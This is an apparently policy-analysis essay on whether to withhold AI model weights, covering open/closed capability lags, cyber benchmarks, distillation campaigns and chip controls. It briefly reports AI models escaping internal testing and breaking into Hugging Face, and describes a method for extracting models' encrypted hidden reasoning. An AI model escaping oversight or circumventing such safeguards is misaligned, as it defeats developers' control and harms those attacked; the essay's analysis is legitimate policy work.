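Option value doesn't lead to this conclusion because, although it is never negative, it can easily be smaller than the benefit lost by going another period without the model. In the example, waiting a second period would teach the developer nothing and eliminate the remaining benefit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding when to adopt AI, and finds "no general rule to deploy faster or to wait longer".

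A developer that withholds weights for this reason should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, roughly when, and which result would lead it to publish. The precautionary principle in international treaties, which covers threats of serious and irreversible damage, is also easier to defend when it is tied to expected learning. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) treat it as a way to handle risks while information about them is still arriving, which makes it a reason for provisional measures. Once the useful tests are finished, the option value of waiting is mostly gone, even if the answer is still unclear. The case for withholding then has to rest on the expected harm of publishing being greater than the benefit.

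In practice, the two sides agree more on testing than on what should happen afterwards. Brooks would, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation and document their reasons before releasing a model, which already means a short wait. He disagrees with advocates of withholding when the evaluation is inconclusive, because he would publish by default.

### Restricting only after the first serious harm

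In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander advises AI safety advocates to wait for evidence from actual harm before campaigning to restrict open weights. He describes himself as neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last. He recommends waiting partly for political reasons. He argues that the public resists making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly once it has had some experience of one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Because campaigners have limited influence, he thinks they should use it on dangers for which the first "foreshock" would come too late.

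By this test, Alexander would act early against a takeover by superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He would wait on hacking, since criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism, though he notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks a minor attack would be enough to bring a ban. Meanwhile, people would keep a technology that could make them less dependent on large companies.

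A ban after the first attack can't recall the model the attackers used, or any other model published by then. Mowshowitz had made this point a few days earlier, writing of a published model that "once that ship sails, it sails". He agreed that smaller disasters would probably come first and give people a chance to react, but he expected little action until people were hurt.

How much this matters depends on how suddenly the danger grows. If it grows in small steps, the models in circulation when the ban begins will be only a little more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm. Society would have to live with that level of danger, which may be tolerable for hacking. It would be less tolerable if legislators took a year to act while developers kept publishing models, or if people found ways to make the old models more capable.

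Alexander's argument is much weaker for contagious diseases. His examples of classic biological weapons are anthrax, ricin and botulinum, none of which normally spreads from person to person, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. With a contagious virus, there might be no small attack first to serve as a warning. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, worries that capable models could help people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that models might go from mildly to extremely dangerous before anyone attempts one. He replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone should alarm people in time. But alarm about hacking will help against a biological attack only if it leads to restrictions before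 anyone publishes a model that can assist with one.

People also have to recognise the foreshock when it comes. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from internal testing at OpenAI, so the break-in was not a test of open weights. In late October, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a wave of hacks, most of the important ones by security testers and well-meaning hackers, with no major damage so far. A week later, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that thieves had taken billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and separately that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had been able to compromise Firefox. The Binance theft is easily large enough to be Alexander's foreshock, but it would count only if investigators traced it to an open model. That can be difficult, because a developer has no record of what people do with private copies.

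## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The rival-state objection assumes that an open-weight model as good as the withheld one will appear soon. Nobody can know that in advance, but several groups have measured how long earlier open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones. Most recent estimates fall between three and eight months. They differ because the groups used different tests and rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

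### How test scores become months

Researchers calculate the lag by giving many models the same test, finding the earliest closed model that did at least as well as a given open-weight model, and counting the months between the two release dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

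The measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because scores seldom match exactly. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is eight months from GPT-5 and five from Gemini 3 Pro. Given the margin of error, K2.6's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may have matched a newer model than either.

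### Overall capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the gap with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Individual cases varied much more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while the largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed model when Meta published it in July 2024 and stayed level until September.

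In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. That choice of standard makes more difference than everything that changed between the October and May estimates.

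CAISI arrived at a longer lag. On 1 May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. CAISI borrowed its method from the people who design school exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's version of the scale, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

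The gap varied widely by subject. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of three sets of competition mathematics, but it solved only 32 per cent of a set of hard hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. CAISI had seen the same pattern in late 2025 in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 89.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8, but only 40 per cent on a hacking test, against 73.5. An average lag can therefore understate the lag in the abilities that worry people most.

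### Cyberattack skills

Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what models can do in cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is AISI's first public comparison of open and closed models.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

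A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at cyberattacks even when it was new.

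AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the results from its test networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of these networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble following a long plan.

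Other groups have reached similar figures with different tests. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs. By that measure, the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The latest measurement, from 16 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

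There is no comparable estimate for biological weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The company said K3 performed close to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Within hours K3 topped Arena's widely followed coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the American lead to "weeks". In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*,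 a technology executive noted that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and predicted that it would soon disappear.

A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It included ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model is given a flaw and must turn it into the most powerful attack it can. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The institutes also ran K3 ten times on "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench score of the leading American models.

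| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. It completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

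The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table overstates the help an ordinary customer would have got from those models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

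Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, and his best guess was six. He also noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that score holds, K3 was a normal step in Chinese progress, helped by its size, which was the largest of any open model so far.

The July claims had some basis, because K3 was excellent at some things. In front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), judges who compared its work with that of other models preferred it about 76 per cent of the time. "Caught up" was a fair description for that skill, but it was badly wrong for exploit development. The prediction that the gap would soon vanish has not held up either. Three months later, Epoch put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months. Epoch used a different test from AISI's, so its figure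 doesn't prove that the lag had grown, but it is hard to reconcile with a lag that was shrinking to zero.

### The wider gap of late 2026

In October 2026, sources reached opposite conclusions about whether China was catching up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the benchmark LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. That gap of about 3 per cent was down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

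On 28 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder one. Tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60 per cent of the new index's weight, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, and practical work by AI agents counts for much more than before. One coding test is scored on whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, whereas older tests mostly checked that the code ran. On this index, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

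The best open model was 3 points behind the leader under the old index and 12 points behind under the new one. The models themselves had not changed, so this widening came from the change of index. By early December, the gap had grown to 18 points because closed models had improved. Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, almost the same as in October.

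The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that K3.1 Pro now ranks 12th and that no Chinese model is in the top ten. The old index ranked the same model fourth. 祁 thinks the new tests are more reasonable, because complex coding and long independent work are better tests of a model than knowledge questions.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, projects a lag of up to nine months, the largest recent figure. The projection adds the expected effects of tighter limits on chips and distillation to Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. Nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag for the current models, though it would not be surprising if the next measurement exceeded Epoch's October figure.

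### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models vary widely with the test. The lag is about two months on DeepSeek's own results, five months on AISI's short hacking tasks, more than seven on the simulated network, and eight on CAISI's mixture of subjects.

Part of the reason is that developers choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. But CAISI is an agency of one of the competing governments, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it may have a political agenda. The article notes that in May CAISI's chart showed a widening American lead, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady one.

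Public tests also tend to overstate the ability of open models, because the questions can end up in training data and developers can prepare models for them. GLM-5.2 solved 75 per cent of a well-known public set of programming problems, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may not be wider only because PortBench is private, since it also tests a different task, rewriting a program in another language.

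In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do because they want to appear close behind, but he thinks it would be naive to say they do nothing else. Open models trail badly on some unusual tests but do unexpectedly well on many others. They lagged closed models by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which developers are unlikely to have practised for.

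Another source of disagreement is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the length of task GPT-5.3-Codex could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours of expert work to 10.5 when it had 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, nearly twice the 12 points that separated it from K3.1 Pro.

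AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its set-up for them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, which doesn't account for differences in price. At advertised rates, one full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might make up for part of V4 Pro's weakness.

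Most lags would be longer if they were measured from when a developer finished a model instead of when it released it. Epoch AI notes that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and its index leaves out models without enough public results. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, which would shorten the lag between countries but not change what the public can download.

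A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability between two models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can manage has recently doubled every 5.7 months, and that GLM-5 lags by the same 5.7 months. An open model that far behind would manage tasks about half as long. If closed models improve faster, the same lag in months will mean a larger difference in ability. Mowshowitz made this point about K3 when he wrote that "the months are denser now".

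No one can measure a lag until the open model catches up. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict when open models would match them. K3 failed to turn any of the 41 flaws into full code execution, so the lag in that ability was still growing in July.

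### Two lags, and the delay from withholding

Most of these estimates compare either open models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. People treat the two comparisons as interchangeable because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and the best closed ones American. But in 2024 Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, caught up with the best closed models without narrowing the gap between Chinese and American ones.

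The lags of Chinese and open-weight models differed again for a few days in October 2026, this time with open-weight models further behind. Moonshot was already offering K3.1 Pro as a service but did not plan to publish its weights until 4 November. On the new Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model was therefore 12 points behind the leader, while the best model anyone could download was 26 points behind. That difference could last much longer if Chinese developers started keeping their strongest models closed. People who want to run a model on an ordinary graphics card have to wait longer still, though in August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to do so matched the frontier within a year.

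Both lags partly reflect differences in chips, money, skill and access to other models' outputs, so they can change even if no developer changes its policy on weights. They therefore don't measure how long withholding delays outsiders. Measuring that would require comparing when outsiders get an equivalent model with when they would have had one if the developer had published the weights.

If the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier and a developer withholds a model that is four months behind, outsiders will have an equivalent about two months later than if it had been released. For a model at the frontier, the delay could be close to six months, or longer if other developers would have used the published weights to build something better.

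## By what routes does a withheld capability spread?

When a developer withholds a model's weights, outsiders can still obtain models with similar abilities. Another developer can train an equivalent model, with help from published research or from people who learned the methods elsewhere. It can also distil the closed model by training on outputs from the service that sells access to it. Or someone can steal or leak the weights. How long withholding delays the spread depends on how long these routes take.

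### Training an equivalent

The surest route needs no access to the withheld model. Training methods keep improving, so the same ability takes less computing power every year. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fraction f of the computing power behind a model could match it after about

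8 × log₂(1/f) months

from better methods alone. With half the computing power the wait is 8 months, and with a tenth it is about 27. This is a rough guide, because the margin of error ran from 5 to 14 months per halving, which puts the second figure anywhere between 17 and 47 months.

The cost of reproducing older models has fallen at a similar rate. In 2019 two graduate students spent about $50,000 on computing to reproduce GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI was then withholding. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672.

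Withholding a capability can therefore only delay its spread, because other developers can train their own models to match it. By this arithmetic, though, the delay should be longer than the six to seven months by which open-weight models trailed in October 2026. A developer would need more than half of the leader's computing power to stay that close. Either the Chinese developers have more chips than their complaints about shortages suggest, or their own methods are improving unusually fast, or they are taking shortcuts. There is some evidence for all three.

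Withholding the weights denies other developers a head start, though it doesn't stop them from training their own models. A developer that could download a frontier model would skip the most expensive stage of training and use its chips to improve that model.

### Published research and people who move

A developer can withhold a model and still give away the method. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost every current language model. Leading developers have become more secretive since then, but secrecy about methods has not lasted long. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users and published little about how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on many tests, together with the weights and a paper explaining the training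 method.

Research also passes from Chinese developers to American ones. Moonshot published two of Kimi K3's main design changes before it launched the model, and American developers are free to use them. Moonshot reported that these and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the model's predecessor.

People carry knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then returned to China to start the company, according to a CNN profile carried by Antena 3. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* adds that he had worked at Google and Meta. Nobody has measured how much such moves shorten the lag. Yang's case suggests that much of what people carry is general skill, since he trained before any frontier chatbot existed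 to copy. Withholding weights affects neither papers nor careers. To block these routes, a developer would have to keep its methods secret and stop its staff from leaving, which would slow its own research too.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a weaker model using only a closed model's outputs. Records of the closed model's reasoning are more useful than its final answers because they show the steps. The closed model can also grade the weaker model's work or write practice tasks for it.

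Most leading developers forbid competitors from distilling their models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

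MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying of a closed model can therefore begin within a day of its launch.

Anthropic's next report, in September, gave much larger numbers. The table combines the February figures with those in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

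| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million exchanges (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | None reported | 3.4 million (June and July) |

The table shows that bans in the first half of the year had not stopped distillation. It can't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detection. Moonshot had also passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, nearly 300,000 times in ten days.

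These accusations come from a company that competes with the accused and has long argued for tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But others have reached similar conclusions. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024. Perhaps the most useful evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. Reuters concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували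 розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

The dispute became a diplomatic one over Kimi K3. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns on an industrial scale. On 22 July he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that he was considering sanctions. Neither official published any evidence.

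Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless, said American companies had distilled Chinese models, and pointed to the short time between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had made the same point by joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on the 15th. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him alongside experts who called the accusations reckless.

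Xian's dates are misleading because Anthropic was restoring Fable on 1 July after the government's suspension, and customers had been using it before 12 June. Moonshot therefore had longer than 15 days, though still too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch. In a few weeks it could, however, have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, when a developer refines an existing model. The timing rules out that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but not that Fable contributed to it.

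Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, made the same point about timing to TechCrunch, also citing 1 July. Nathan Lambert gave a better reason for doubt when he told TechCrunch that distillation matters less as models improve. Results close to the frontier now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and this takes a lot of computing power no matter how many answers a developer has collected.

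K3's weakness at cyberattacks may be indirect evidence that a model's filters can keep a capability from spreading to models trained on its answers. The Decoder suggests that Claude's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general coding but not exploit development. K3's results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that exploit development is hard and Moonshot was behind.

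The evidence that Moonshot trained on older Claude models is fairly strong, given the volume of traffic Anthropic attributes to Moonshot during K3's development. There is much less evidence that K3's performance came from Fable in particular.

### How well do the defences work?

Developers have to show customers a model's answers, so they have concentrated on hiding its reasoning. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer as a block, which the customer's software returns with the next request. In July 2026 attackers tried to get round this by taking an encrypted block from one conversation and asking a model in another to write out its contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first attempts to the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that over 4,000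 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and that OpenAI had shut the campaign down by 28 July.

OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Most of the users' requests came a week after K3's launch, so this campaign can't explain K3. In early July, independent researchers tested the same method on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got weaker models to write out the hidden reasoning of stronger ones until the companies blocked it.

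On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times less reasoning from Claude than before, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports. It had restricted how reasoning records move between accounts, added a filter that looks for attempts to extract them, and started charging repeat offenders for blocked requests. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by turning this traffic away. Honest customers can also be charged for legitimate requests that the filter blocks by mistake, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Clubic notes that the figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that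 the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

Even a 99 per cent cut in suspicious exchanges may leave many. In September Anthropic counted almost 200 million, and 1 per cent of that is almost 2 million. About a thousand s1 examples, which came from a Google model, can turn an older model into a reasoning model. Small samples seem to be enough to teach a style of reasoning, though probably not every skill a frontier model has.

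Still, the defences have reportedly slowed Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites anonymous people inside the companies as saying that better safeguards partly caused delays to Z.ai's next flagship model and also slowed Moonshot. The source on Moonshot said the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, one developer's defences partly divert copying to other developers' models, and they will protect a capability only if every company that has it defends it about equally well. A congressional report described by ASIS International also found that Chinese users had kept their access through intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls.

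Distillation can also copy only the abilities that a closed service reveals in its outputs. Anthropic's September report says that Z.ai first tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too hard to get through, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could then build complete exploits. The safeguards therefore protected Fable's cyber abilities but not those of Opus 4.6.

Withholding the weights slows distillation but cannot end it while the model is on sale. If the weights were public, a distiller could ask unlimited questions and read all the reasoning, and nobody could cut off its access. A developer could prevent distillation completely only by keeping the model from the public, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.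 That seems right for copying alone, since a copier always needs something to copy, but a developer can combine distillation with its own research.

### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer's filters hide. Withholding protects against theft only as well as the developer secures the weights.

The best-known study of that security is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Nevo and colleagues listed 38 kinds of attack, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five levels of protection, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They concluded that the highest level was not yet possible and would take years of work, probably with help from governments.

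Two years later, there is little public information to replace that assessment. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls. It was meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but explicitly excluded states that target the company with their best methods. One of the controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but 144 days at one megabit per second. The slower speed gives defenders time to notice a theft, provided the thief can't find another way to get the data out.

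The known thefts from AI developers involve designs and documents more than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese start-ups. There seems to be no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. That is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a spy agency that stole them would say nothing and the developer might never find out. Developers must now worry about their own models as well, after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face.

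Leaks usually come from people who have permission to hold the weights. LLaMA leaked this way, as did a model from the French company Mistral that an employee of one of its early customers posted online in January 2024. Withholding makes leaks less likely by keeping the number of copies small, since the weights could leak from any cloud company or outside laboratory that receives them.

A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so public access is still delayed. A leak has the same effect as publication, but without a licence and perhaps before the developer has finished testing.

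### Why chips matter

A file of weights costs almost nothing to copy, but the chips needed to produce it are scarce, and only a few companies can manufacture the best ones. The chips sit in large data centers that use a lot of electricity, and customs officers can stop shipments of them. Governments therefore have a much better chance of controlling chips than files.

Publishing weights also undermines chip controls. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing, but anyone who gets the weights needs chips only to run the model. According to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, K3 needs racks of Nvidia processors costing $4 million to $6 million each to run well. That is still a small part of what it costs to train a leading model. If an American company published its best model, Chinese companies would get a model trained on chips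 that American law forbids them to buy.

Chinese developers benefit in the same way when they publish weights. Mint attributes their enthusiasm for open weights partly to a lack of chips, since a Chinese company that can't serve all its customers can let American hosts with plenty of Nvidia processors do it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted that its own service was very slow.

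### Did chip controls slow China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers have struggled to do without American chips, which is the clearest sign that the restrictions hurt. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, which officials had encouraged it to use. The difference in hardware is still large. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do up to 25 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

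Chinese companies got round the controls in several ways. Mint reported in 2025 that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China since April. Kratsios accused Moonshot of having Nvidia's restricted GB300 processors, and in July 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed a formal investigation into Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. The biggest gap was that a Chinese company could legally rent American chips in a data centre in another country without importing anything.

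A new American rule closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing equivalent to more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips from data centres outside the United States. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November, may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. It also reports that Moonshot, which rents most of its computing abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive in the middle of 2027.

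The rule can't have caused the delays that had already happened, because it was only a week old when Reuters reported them. Operators already renting to Chinese companies also have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The only delays insiders have explained so far are the ones they blame partly on the defences against distillation. The effect of the rental rule is still a forecast, and the companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

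Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation should take effect sooner, because they affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing should have more effect on the next generation. He expects the American lead to widen in the near term. But the limits will also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which could make those developers harder to restrict later. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for whether systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

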